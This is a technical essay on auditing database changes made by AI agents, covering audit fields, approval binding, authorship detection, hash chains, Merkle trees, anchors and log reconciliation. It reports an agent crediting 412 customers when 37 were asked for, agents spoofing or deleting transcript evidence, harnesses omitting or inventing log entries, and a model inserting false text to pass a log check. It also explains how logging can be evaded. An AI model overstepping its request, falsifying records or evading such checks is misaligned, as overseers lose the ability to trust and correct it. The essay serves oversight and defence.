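When Erik types an UPDATE into a console, he composes and authorises it, and the console sends it. For the billing job, a developer composed the SQL months ago, a manager approved the release, and a scheduler runs it every night. In Dana's case, the support agent composed the UPDATE in m-204 and the MCP server executed it. It is harder to say whether the UPDATE was authorised, because the shop's credit rule permitted all 412 credits but Dana had asked for only 37.

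### Three fields or a single flag

An audit record can answer each question in its own field and point to the evidence:

```
{
  "composed_by": {"type": "agent", "id": "support-agent",
                  "evidence": "m-204"},
  "authorised_by": [
    {"type": "person", "id": "dana",
     "evidence": "request in r-17", "covers": "37 credits"},
    {"type": "rule", "id": "credit rule v3",
     "evidence": "policy verdict for t-88", "covers": "412 credits"}
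  ],
  "executed_by": {"type": "service", "id": "shop-mcp",
                  "evidence": "transaction 90211"}
}
```

An alternative is a single true-or-false field, such as `ai_generated`. It is easy to add, and a manager can count the flagged changes without knowing anything about runs or grants. People are also more likely to fill it in, and a flag that is always filled in may be more useful than three fields that everybody leaves at "unknown". If an organization has one agent with its own login, and nobody uses the agent's SQL anywhere else, the login alone is enough to set the flag correctly.

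The flag becomes unreliable when a change has several sources. If Erik pastes an agent's UPDATE into his console, one colleague might reasonably set the flag because a model wrote the SQL, while another might just as reasonably leave it unset because Erik ran it. The shop should store the three fields, since it can't recover them from a flag, and calculate the flag from them only for reports.

Each field also needs to allow "unknown". *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contribution to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI tools had only provided autocompletion, and the commits (saved sets of code changes) carried no agent's signature. The available evidence doesn't show who was right, so anyone filling in a yes-or-no field would be recording a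 guess as fact.

Recording what evidence is missing makes an "unknown" more useful. In Zhao's example, a mail gateway logs four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's own log has only three. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the same account. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the fourth email. For a change under `app_service`, the shop could write "unknown: connection log doesn't identify the program".

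### Hard cases

The table gives the correct attribution for each case, assuming the case happened as described. The last column lists the record an investigator would need to confirm that it did.

| Case | Database log shows | Composed by | Authorised by | Executed by | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik pastes an agent's SQL into a console | Erik's login | Agent | Erik | Console | Stored model output with the same text and an earlier time |
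| Dana approves an agent's statement | Agent's login | Agent | Dana, if her approval covers this statement | MCP server | Approval held by the authorisation server |
| An agent writes a migration, and a deployment pipeline runs it days later | Pipeline's login | Agent | Whoever approved the code | Pipeline | Commit identifier in the pipeline's log, and the agent's run in the commit |
| An agent creates a trigger | Login of the next person to change the table | Agent, for the trigger's part | Whoever approved the trigger | Database, inside that person's transaction | Logged CREATE commands with their tool call |
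| An agent schedules a job | Job owner's login | Agent | Whoever approved the job | Scheduler | Scheduler's history, and the tool call that created the job |
| An agent uses Dana's own credential | Dana's login | Agent | Unknown without a separate approval | MCP server | Tool call in the trace, with its identifier in the database |
| One agent delegates to another | Second agent's login, or a shared one | Second agent | Original principal, within the limits passed on | Second agent's MCP server | Delegation record connecting the two runs |
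| A pipeline asks a model for a value | Pipeline's login and usual statement | Developer for the SQL, model for the value | Whoever approved the pipeline | Pipeline | Model call identifier stored with the value |

To check whether Erik pasted SQL from a model, the shop can search its stored model outputs for the text of his statement. A match is convincing evidence that the model wrote a 40-line UPDATE with an unusual calculation, but not that it wrote `DELETE FROM carts WHERE id = 12`, which Erik could easily have written himself. If he used a chatbot outside the company, the shop may have no output to search. If he edited the SQL before running it, he and the agent both wrote it.

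A migration is a script that changes a database's structure or data as part of a software release. The pipeline that runs it can set the commit identifier as a transaction label, as the MCP server does with t-88. This label identifies the commit, but not necessarily the agent that wrote it. Coding agents often add a line to the commit message that names them, but Horikawa and colleagues point out that users can change or disable this. They recommend signed commit metadata that survives later editing and merging.

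A trigger can combine a person's change and an agent's change in a single row change. Suppose an agent creates a trigger that adds five euros of credit whenever somebody corrects a customer's address. In November, Erik corrects an address, and the history shows one row change under his login, with a new address and five extra euros. His UPDATE set only the address. To trace the credit to the agent, an investigator has to look up which triggers the table had that day and find the tool call that created this one. The log of structural changes therefore has to go back to the trigger's creation, which may be years before the row change.

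When a pipeline calls a model, the SQL may be the same every night. For example, a job might ask a model to rate each complaint from 1 to 5 and store the answer with `UPDATE complaints SET urgency = $1 WHERE id = $2`. A developer wrote the statement, but the model chose the value of `$1`. Unless the pipeline stores the model call's ID with the rating, nobody can tell from the database log that a model was involved.

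Delegation creates a different gap in the record. Nian and colleagues describe a log that includes a call by agent B but omits that agent A gave it the task, so nobody can trace the call back to the person who asked. Permissions don't necessarily show which agent made a change, because both may be able to make it. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined which participants in 13 configurations of three coding agents could bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. In all three configurations of OpenAI's Codex, an agent that the main assistant had started could do as much as the assistant itself.

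### What makes an approval evidence

Suppose the shop's credit rule had required a person to approve t-88, and the chat window had shown Dana a button labelled "Credit late deliveries". She clicks it without ever seeing `WHERE region = 'north'`, and the harness logs "approved by dana".

This log entry doesn't identify the statement that she approved, and it comes from the same software that needed her permission. Zhao's authorisation condition covers both problems. It applies to a policy under which a person must approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect. Zhao proves that if only the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) records the approval, or if the independent records leave out one of those arguments, no sound rule for reading the records can confirm that every action met the policy.

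The proof compares a history in which Dana approved the UPDATE with one in which nobody did but the harness's log contains the same entry. The records are identical, so an auditor must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "approved" would be wrong in the second. The proof assumes that independent systems record events accurately and that an approval from a signed-in account comes from its owner, so it doesn't cover a colleague who approves a change from Dana's unlocked computer.

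Zhao illustrates the condition with an invented company that requires a person's approval for emails with attachments. The agent sends one such email after a confirmation in its chat interface. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the authorisation server's complete log shows no permission for it. That email disproves the claim that every email met the policy. For another email, the agent, the authorisation server and the gateway all record the same recipient and the same fingerprint of the attachment, so an auditor can confirm the approval.

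SQL needs an even tighter binding than email. An email's arguments contain the recipient's address, but the effect of an UPDATE also depends on what the table contains when it runs. If Dana approved the statement at 10:30, when 400 customers lived in the region, the database could still credit 412 at 10:42. Her approval should therefore include the expected number of rows:

```
{
  "approver": {"type": "person", "id": "dana"},
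  "database": "shop",
  "statement_sha256": "b7e14c09...",
  "parameters": [],
  "expected_rows": 412,
  "text_shown": "Credit 10 euros to 412 customers in region north",
  "valid_until": "2026-09-14T10:50:00Z",
  "recorded_by": "auth.shop.example"
}
```

The MCP server can get the expected row count by running a SELECT with the same condition. Before it sends the UPDATE, it checks the statement's fingerprint and parameters against the approval. Before it commits, it compares the number of rows updated with the expected count and rolls back if they differ. The counts could still match if the UPDATE changed a different set of 412 customers, so for balances the shop could also compare a fingerprint of the sorted customer numbers.

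The approval also has to exist outside the agent's own interface. The IETF's AIMS draft suggests that the authorisation server contact the user separately, for example with a push notification to an authenticator app on their phone. The draft says the standard it proposes for this doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation mid-task, so further design work may be necessary. A grant from the server isn't enough by itself, because a token with the scope `credit:write` would cover both 37 credits and 412 credits.

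One objection is that people who must approve every statement will soon stop reading them. Zhao accepts that approving actions one at a time may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, and recommends approving a limited batch instead. Dana could approve a list of 37 customer numbers and a 10-euro credit for each. The agent could then apply the credits in several statements without asking again, and an auditor could still check each one against the list.

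The approver's type also matters, because an approval doesn't always come from a person. Chen and colleagues found that in Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes required both the assistant and the user. In its "Approve for me" mode, those 279 also required a reviewer, which was another language model. The assistant could bring about the other 318 alone in either mode. An investigator who knows only that approvals were switched on can't conclude that a person approved a particular change.

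Even a perfectly bound approval doesn't show what the approver understood. According to Zhao, neither a confirmation nor a grant can show this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias, but a log of confirmations is not evidence that they can do either.

With the button labelled "Credit late deliveries", the shop could say only that somebody using Dana's account agreed to credit late deliveries, not that she approved the UPDATE. With the fuller record above, it could say that she approved a statement affecting 412 customers, and that the screen showed that number. She might have noticed that it was far more than 37. She might also have clicked without reading, or assumed that the agent had found more late parcels than she knew about. The stored text would help an investigator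 ask her sensible questions, but it wouldn't show which of these happened.

### Inferring authorship from behaviour

When these records are missing, an investigator may use the style of the SQL or the timing of statements in the session to guess whether an agent made the change. Most of the evidence on such guesses comes from software development, where researchers can study millions of public commits.

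Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the signatures of five coding agents, and trained detectors to separate agents' commits from people's. In their full test set, 5.9% of commits came from agents. The best detector there ranked a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time, but it found only about half of the agents' commits, and only 33% of the commits it flagged came from agents (its precision). Out of 1,000 commits, it would flag roughly 88, 59 of them wrongly, and miss 30 agent commits. Some of the apparent errors may be undisclosed agent commits, because the researchers counted a commit as human when they found no sign of AI or of an automated account.

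Agents' changes would probably be harder to identify in SQL than in commits. Most of the signal came from the commit message. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. An UPDATE usually arrives without a message, so the closest comparison is a detector that uses only the changed code. It found 39% of the agents' commits, with a precision of 15%. Out of 1,000 commits, it would flag about 157, and about 23 of those would be from agents. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size, the code-only detector did little better than chance.

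The detectors also performed poorly on agents missing from their training data. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, one detector found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the threshold chosen for the other agents. Performance on Copilot's commits fell and then recovered over about a year, though the detector hadn't changed, possibly because Copilot's message templates became less common for a while. A team that updates its agent's model every few months would face the same problem. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that such detectors can help people decide which commits to review first but can't replace recorded attribution.

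*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better result, an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.2% across 33,580 pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. But its classifier only identified which of five agents had submitted each request. That is easier than telling agents from people, and it doesn't help if a person might have written the SQL.

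Searching by account name can miss even more. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several methods to find 850,157 commits associated with Claude Code. Searching for its bot account alone found only 3.3% of them, because most of the commits carried a developer's name and mentioned the agent only in the message. Some other agents left almost no trace in commits. Searching the shop's logs for `support_agent` would also miss everything the agent did through pasted SQL, migrations or Dana's own login.

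Timing may be weak evidence that an agent made a change. An agent has to wait for its model between actions, so its commands might come in quick bursts separated by longer gaps. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested for this pattern in browser sessions, where it contributed less to detection than side effects of browser automation, such as the rate of mouse movements and the nearly identical length of every click. Database connections don't carry mouse input, so those signals aren't available there. A person who copies SQL from a text file might also produce bursts and pauses, as might a script that waits for a slow web service.

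Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, call such a script the agent's "behavioural twin", meaning the same program connected to a non-AI service. They ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads on one Windows computer. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin, while their own detector flagged none because it also checked for a connection to a known AI service. The test was too small to estimate error rates for a company's computers, and the detector caught an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. But the result suggests that an investigator would learn more from a record of connections to AI services than from the timing of statements.

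No one appears to have published a test of whether a language model agent's database sessions can be distinguished from a person's or a pipeline's. The closest work predates these agents and uses logs from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, an astronomy project that lets the public query its database. The *SkyServer Traffic Report* grouped requests into sessions by IP address to study how people and bots used SQL. *Detecting coherent explorations in SQL workloads* (2019) cites an estimate that interactive human users accounted for 51% of sessions but 10% of SQL traffic, and notes that human sessions are difficult to extract.

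Zolaktaf, Milani and Pottinger (2020), in *Facilitating SQL Query Composition and Analysis*, tried to predict from the SQL text whether a session came from a bot, another program or a web browser. The training labels were partly guesses, based on the IP address, the behaviour during the session and the client program's self-reported name, which Zolaktaf and colleagues call unreliable. Their categories don't fit an agent well, because an agent is a program that may write a new query for every request, as a person would.

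An investigator could reasonably use style or timing to choose which unexplained changes to examine first. For the change to customer 5107 at 2 a.m. on 30 September, the hour is a good reason to check the scheduler's history. If that history is gone, the investigator should enter "unknown" in all three fields.

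## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

If the scheduler's history for 30 September is missing, somebody may have deleted it, or the scheduler may never have written it. Different safeguards deal with these problems. A record has integrity if nobody has changed or removed entries since a program wrote them, and it is complete if every event of a given kind has an entry.

Integrity also doesn't rule out an entry that was false from the start. Zhao points to the auditing standard ISA 315, which separates "occurrence", meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness. In Dana's case, somebody embarrassed by the mistake might change 412 to 37 in the record of t-88. A harness that crashed might have no record of t-88 at all, and a faulty one might have written 37 originally.

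AI agents, as well as people, might interfere with a log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, documented attempts by agents to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

### How a hash chain exposes edits

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the entry before it. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, gives the usual formula, here slightly simplified:

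hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the text of record i, the sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 32 bytes. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. With invented and shortened hashes, three entries from Dana's run might look like this:

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t-87, SELECT, 20 rows | 0000 | a41c |
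| 2 | t-88, UPDATE, 412 rows | a41c | 7be9 |
| 3 | t-89, SELECT, 1 row | 7be9 | d052 |

Suppose somebody changes 412 to 37 in entry 2. The hash of the new text is 19f3, which doesn't match the stored 7be9. If they replace the stored hash as well, entry 3 still contains 7be9 as its previous hash. To hide the edit, they have to recompute entry 3 and every entry after it.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute a million hashes in well under a minute, and the new chain will be valid. They can also delete entry 3, which leaves a valid chain of two entries. Checking the chain reveals these changes only if somebody else has kept a later hash. If the shop had sent the hash d052 to its accountant at 11:00, no rewritten history could end in the same value.

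The records also need a fixed format, because the same information must always produce the same bytes. Otherwise, two programs might write the fields of a JSON record in different orders, or one might write 10 as 10.0, and they would get different hashes even though nobody changed anything.

### Merkle trees

Checking one old entry in a chain means recomputing every hash from that entry to one the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. *Analysis of Indexing Structures for Immutable Data* (2020) describes it as a tree of hashes. Each leaf is the hash of a block of data, each higher node is the hash of the nodes directly below it, and the hash at the top, the root, serves as a digest of everything. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is:

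root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

The shop can use an inclusion proof to show that record 2 is in the log. It gives an auditor the record, h₁, and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, combines the result with the two supplied hashes, and compares the outcome with the root. The auditor never sees the other three records, which is useful when they concern other customers.

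The proof grows slowly with the log. For a log of four records it needs two extra hashes, and for 10,000 records it needs 14, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that size for PunkGo, a prototype that records what agents do on a personal computer. The paper also cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof. A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that this month's log begins with an unchanged copy of last month's.

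A Merkle tree has the same weakness as a chain. Zhang acknowledges that someone with root access, meaning full control of the computer, can stop PunkGo, change the stored events and rebuild the tree.

### Anchors outside the administrator's reach

An anchor is a copy of the latest hash or root, kept in a place that the log's owner can't alter. It limits a privileged user, who could otherwise rewrite the entire history, to rewriting what came after the anchor. If the shop anchors its log every midnight, an administrator has more than 13 hours to change the record of Dana's UPDATE, which ran at 10:42.

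Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several kinds of anchor:

| Anchor | How the shop would use it | Whom a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Sign the root and send it to an auditor | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Timestamping service | Have an outside service sign the root and the time | The service |
| Transparency log | Publish the root in a public append-only log | The log's operator |
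| Public blockchain | Store the root in a transaction | The blockchain's continued operation |

They conclude that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. A blockchain makes sense mainly when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on an intermediary they both trust. Dana's shop has no such dispute, so a daily timestamp or an email to the accountant would probably be enough.

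*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes distributing anchors through the agent's normal requests to services. A component outside the agent signs each request and includes the current end of its hash chain, so every service the agent uses holds a copy. An administrator can still stop the component, but doing so leaves a provable gap.

Brömme says an anchor shows only that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time, not that the record is true or that the logging program captured the real event.

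#### What Agent Flight Recorder detected

Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python that combines all three techniques. It chains every event, builds a Merkle tree for each batch (of 100 events in the main tests), and puts the batch's root on a blockchain. Each published root also includes the previous one:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next published root is inconsistent with the one before it.

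Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions and measured how often each version noticed:

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write an alternative history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because this design stores each entry's hash only in the next entry. The alternative-history test is the most relevant to the threat of a dishonest administrator. Both versions of the log were internally consistent, so only the anchor showed which one came first. No configuration raised a false alarm.

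The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The paper describes the full system's figures as additions, but its results table gives them as totals, so the actual increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

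The added delay is negligible. The detection rates depend on the test design, which used mostly synthetic events and included no comparison with signed digests or timestamping services. The only real agent data was 38 events from coding tasks, which Bindschaedler and colleagues used to check the overhead.

More importantly, they call completeness an "explicit non-goal". If an action bypasses the recorder, the log contains no trace of it. They also warn that:

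- nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine
- the anchor can't restore a lost record, because it contains only a hash
- an operator can delay anchoring to gain time for changes
- communication outside the recorded tool calls stays invisible

### Ledger tables

Some databases build these techniques into their tables. *GlassDB* (2022) describes a verifiable ledger database as one that protects its data and the data's history. After an operation, the server returns a new digest. It can supply a proof that the new digest extends the old one, and the user checks that proof. Such proofs expose changed data, backdated operations and alternative histories.

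Amazon's QLDB was an early commercial example. According to *Auditable data structures* (2023), it kept an append-only log and let users verify documents with SHA-256 digests, though an outside auditor needed access to the data. Amazon ended support for QLDB in July 2025, so companies that relied on it had to move their history elsewhere. The paper also covers LedgerDB, where clients sign a hash of each request. Outsiders can check that a transaction is included, but not that the database's whole history is consistent.

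SQL Server and Azure SQL offer ledger tables. An updatable ledger table keeps earlier row versions, much like a temporal table. The server also hashes each transaction into a chain and records the login that started it. The administrator has to store the resulting digests outside the server, since a person who controls the server's files could otherwise rebuild the chain. Oracle's blockchain tables accept new rows but no updates, so they suit an audit table better than a table of customer balances.

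If Dana's shop had used a ledger table for its customers, it could prove that customer 5107's balance went from 0 to 10 euros and that nobody had edited that history. The proof wouldn't include the link to model call m-204. To protect that link too, the shop would have to put the context rows with t-88 in a ledger table.

PostgreSQL has no built-in ledger tables, so the shop would need to chain and anchor its change events in a separate store. *Verity* (2019) instead keeps fingerprints of rows on a blockchain. If an insider edits a row directly, the mismatch appears the next time somebody reads that row through Verity, so an altered row that nobody reads could go unnoticed for years.

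### A valid chain around a false record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the program that writes the log records something false. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, a harness for coding agents, then made aider omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, but a log kept outside the harness revealed every falsehood.

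Zhao accurately reports that the hash chain flagged none of the 28 false records and the outside log flagged all 28. But no chain could have flagged them, because the harness calculated its hashes from records that were already false. The result therefore demonstrates a point of logic more than it measures a detection rate. Dai and colleagues also describe this as the easiest test of their outside log, because they knew in advance what was false.

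None of the 16 agent frameworks in their source code audit kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log that the framework wrote itself, and the other 13 had no such log. Language models read the code, but two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, and neither found a framework that passed.

The code audit strengthens the finding by Wang and colleagues that descriptions of agent tracing systems don't mention tamper-evidence or signing. That finding is weaker by itself because a system can have a feature that its paper never mentions. Their survey also covers a curated set of works and had no independent second coder. The audit avoids the first problem but leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

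#### Can a careful reader spot the change?

Dai and colleagues had five harnesses work on 14 coding tasks, then made one change in each of 115 records. They asked three language models and a panel of people whether each record was altered, mixing in the originals:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
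| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. Before using the alterations, Dai and colleagues checked that a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. Clumsier alterations would presumably be easier to catch.

The same three models correctly identified the fault behind a run in 74% to 91% of cases. An investigator could therefore understand an incident correctly from its trace and still miss a forged line.

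#### What the second log added

In Hearsay, one part of the outside log stores every message between the harness and the model, and the other stores which processes ran and which files changed. A program then compares this log with the harness's record. The harness omitted anything that appears only in the outside log, and invented or rewrote anything that appears only in its own record.

This method found 109 alterations in 115 altered records that had not been used to develop the comparison rules. However, with the exceptions chosen beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. After Dai and colleagues added more exceptions, it flagged only one. They then settled all the rules before a third set of runs. This time the method found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

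The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, another coding harness, rejected the reply and saved neither the calls nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 of the 28 runs in the third set, though each record looked complete.

Two further experiments tested such checks. In the first, a model that knew the rules tried to insert false text without detection. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence, because the check only tested whether the outside log contained that sentence. A stricter version, which let each outside entry confirm only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. In the second experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the stored messages also contained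 the false result. The log of processes still showed the failure in all 11 runs where a failure had occurred.

The experiments used coding tasks of up to seven minutes and no business databases. Dai and colleagues also assumed that the person running the outside log was honest. They partly checked this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which all matched the log.

### What the second log must cover

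Better protection for the harness's log can't replace a second log, for the same reason that the harness's own record of an approval proves little. Suppose the agent issued one extra credit in September, against the shop's rules, and the harness never logged it. The log would look the same as if the credit had never happened, so nobody could use it to confirm that every credit followed the rules.

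From this, Zhao proves a general coverage condition. If a forbidden action could happen without changing any independent record, no sound rule can confirm that all actions were allowed. Signing, chaining or anchoring the harness's entries doesn't help, because an unrecorded action changes none of them. Disproving the claim that all actions were allowed is easier, since one forbidden action is enough.

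The proofs rest on assumptions that may not hold at a real company. Zhao assumes that the operator's log can omit actions but never invent them, yet the harnesses in Hearsay show that invention is possible. The coverage result still holds if invented entries are allowed, because they only increase the number of histories that fit the same log. But an auditor could no longer prove a violation from the agent's own entry alone and would need another record that the action took place.

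Zhao also assumes that independent systems accurately record everything that passes through them. A database comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. PostgreSQL needs its transaction log to recover from crashes, so ordinary changes reliably reach the log, but changes to tables marked "unlogged" do not. The text log is less reliable because a full disk or an overloaded logging service can cause it to lose lines.

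The third assumption is that the operator can't alter the independent record. This depends on permissions, and at many companies the same few people administer both the harness and the database. Even if all the assumptions hold, Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the shop would still need to show that the agent had no other way to reach the data.

### When the database's log counts as independent

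A database has to process every write, and the harness doesn't control how the server logs it. This makes the server's log a natural second record, often at no extra cost. It stops being independent in some common setups:

- **The agent shares `app_service`.** The log can't separate the agent's writes from those of other programs.
- **The agent is a superuser.** It can switch logging off. In PostgreSQL, a superuser can also run operating-system commands from SQL, which may be enough to edit the log files.
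- **The agent can edit the history tables.** It could then delete the rows that its own changes produced.
- **The logs stay on a machine that the harness can write to.** A faulty or compromised harness could alter both records.

The shop can avoid these problems by giving the agent an ordinary login that owns no tables and by sending the server's log straight to separate storage, using credentials that the harness doesn't have. In their third set of runs, Dai and colleagues similarly used separate database roles for the two parts of their outside log and let the harness reach the network only through the logging program.

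A regular heartbeat, such as one signed entry per minute, helps detect outages. If the entries stop between 02:10 and 02:25, the record may be incomplete for those 15 minutes. *Agent Authenticator* includes a heartbeat for this purpose.

The context table from the earlier example, `tool_call_tx`, isn't an independent record, because the MCP server fills it under the agent's login. A list of all the agent's transactions has to come from the database server's own log.

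### Reconciling 1,204 calls with 1,209 transactions

Metere describes the two-way comparison with sets. Let D be the changes that really happened and S the successful changes that the agent's log reports. Each change is identified by its type and target, and repeated changes count separately. A complete and truthful log has D = S. There are three ways for the two to differ:

- **D contains something that S lacks.** The agent bypassed the logging, or an operation that the log calls a failure took partial effect.
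- **S contains something that D lacks.** The log reports work that never happened.
- **Each contains something that the other lacks.** For example, the log names one target, but the change affected another.

In an invented example, Dana's shop has since given the agent its own login, `support_agent`, and checks the week of 21 to 27 September. As Zhao advises, the shop first writes down the claim, the period, the records and the rule for a verdict. The claim is that every committed transaction in which `support_agent` changed customer data belongs to a tool call in the harness's log. The shop lists the transactions from pgAudit's lines for that login and uses the change events to see which ones committed. The claim fails if any of these committed transactions has no logged call.

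The harness logged 1,204 write calls, including ones that failed, and the database has 1,209 transactions. The shop pairs calls with transactions by the tool call identifier in the SQL comment, using each entry at most once. This gives 1,198 pairs and leaves six calls and 11 transactions unmatched, a larger discrepancy than the difference of five between the totals.

The six calls turn out to have these causes:

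| Calls | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The database rolled the transaction back | Errors in the server's log |
| 1 | The MCP server refused the call under the credit rule | Policy record; no statement in the server's log |
| 1 | The call came just before midnight on Sunday, and the commit just after | Transaction in the following week |
| 1 | The harness was connected to the test database | Matching statement in that database's log |

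If the last call hadn't appeared in any database log, the shop would have to consider whether the harness had reported a change that never happened.

The 11 transactions have these causes:

| Transactions | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One call changed customers in six batches, and only the first batch counted as its pair | The same tool call identifier on all six |
| 1 | The call came just before the week began | Harness log for the previous week |
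| 3 | The harness crashed before saving its latest entries | Restart time; identifiers in the server's log but not in the harness's |
| 2 | Somebody used the agent's password in a console | No identifier; connections from a developer's laptop |

The first six transactions have harmless explanations, and the shop can adjust its matching rules for next week. The other five show that the claim is false. For the three lost entries, the shop should save each call before sending it to the database. For the two console transactions, it should change the password and find out who used it. Until then, the shop doesn't know who made those two changes, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to the agent because of the login.

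The 1,198 pairs need checking too, because a shared identifier doesn't prove that the two entries agree. Metere's comparison ignores timing and content, so it would accept a call for which the harness recorded 37 rows and the database changed 412. The shop should also compare the statement fingerprints and row counts in each pair. Dana's original UPDATE would still pass, because the harness and the database would record the same SQL and 412 rows.

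The comparison also can't find a change that is missing from both logs. To find such a change, the shop can restore last Sunday's backup to a separate server, apply the week's change events in order, and compare the result with the live tables as they stood at the time of the last event. If a balance differs, something changed it without recording an event.

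## Investigating and reversing a harmful change

In the invented example, customer 5107 writes to the shop on 14 October to ask why her September invoice includes 6 euros of credit. Somebody now has to find out what happened and put it right. The work goes in this order:

1. Preserve the logs.
2. Fix the time window.
3. Find the transactions.
4. List the row changes.
5. Trace later reads and writes that depended on them.
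6. Decide what to reverse.
7. Record the reversal.

### From a complaint to 375 wrong credits

Logs can expire during an investigation, so the shop first turns off automatic deletion. It then copies the harness's trace, the server's log, the change events, the scheduler's history and the trigger definitions to storage that the harness can't write to. It should also copy the agent's whole session there before anyone asks the agent to explain what it did, because each question adds text to the session and some harnesses replace older messages with a summary when a session gets long.

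If the agent is still running, the shop also has to stop it. In PostgreSQL, removing a role's right to log in blocks new connections but doesn't close existing ones, so an administrator has to close those separately. If the agent still shared `app_service` with the web shop, these steps would stop the web shop too.

The time window runs from the start of run r-17 to the present, because other programs have used the balances since then. Timestamps may differ between logs. The support application might show local time while the database logs UTC, and the harness's clock might be a few seconds off. The investigator can measure the difference between two logs by comparing their timestamps for an event that appears in both, such as t-88.

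The identifier in the history table then links customer 5107's row to transaction 90211 and model call m-204. The search should also cover other runs that used version 3 of the `run_sql` schema. If that schema made the model more likely to add a region filter, those runs may have made the same mistake for other employees. In this example, 90211 is the only transaction with the mistake.

The transaction changed 412 rows. Using the courier's delivery records, not the agent's summary, the investigator excludes the 37 customers whose parcels arrived late, leaving 375 wrong credits. If the change events lack the old balances, a backup may supply them. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes restoring a database from a chosen moment into a separate service, so the investigator could read the balances from 10:42:06 without touching the live tables. Restoring the live database to that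 moment would correct all 375 balances but also discard a month of orders.

### Finding what depended on the credits

In research on database recovery, one transaction depends on another if it read a value the other wrote. The investigator starts with 90211, adds every transaction that read one of the balances it wrote, then every transaction that read something those transactions wrote, and continues until there is nothing left to add. Everything outside this set can stay as it is.

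Later writes to the same balances are easy to find in the history table:

```
SELECT a.new_row->>'id' AS customer, b.tx, b.changed_at
FROM customer_history a
JOIN customer_history b
  ON coalesce(b.new_row, b.old_row)->>'id' = a.new_row->>'id'
 AND b.changed_at > a.changed_at
WHERE a.tx = '90211'
  AND b.new_row->>'credit_eur'
      IS DISTINCT FROM b.old_row->>'credit_eur';
```

Among the 375 customers, the query finds nine whose balances have changed since. Suppose the scheduler's history has survived and confirms that the nightly billing job made all nine changes, including the one to customer 5107 on 30 September. Each time, the job applied some of the credit to an invoice. The nine invoices therefore belong in the set, along with anything that used them, such as the September revenue report.

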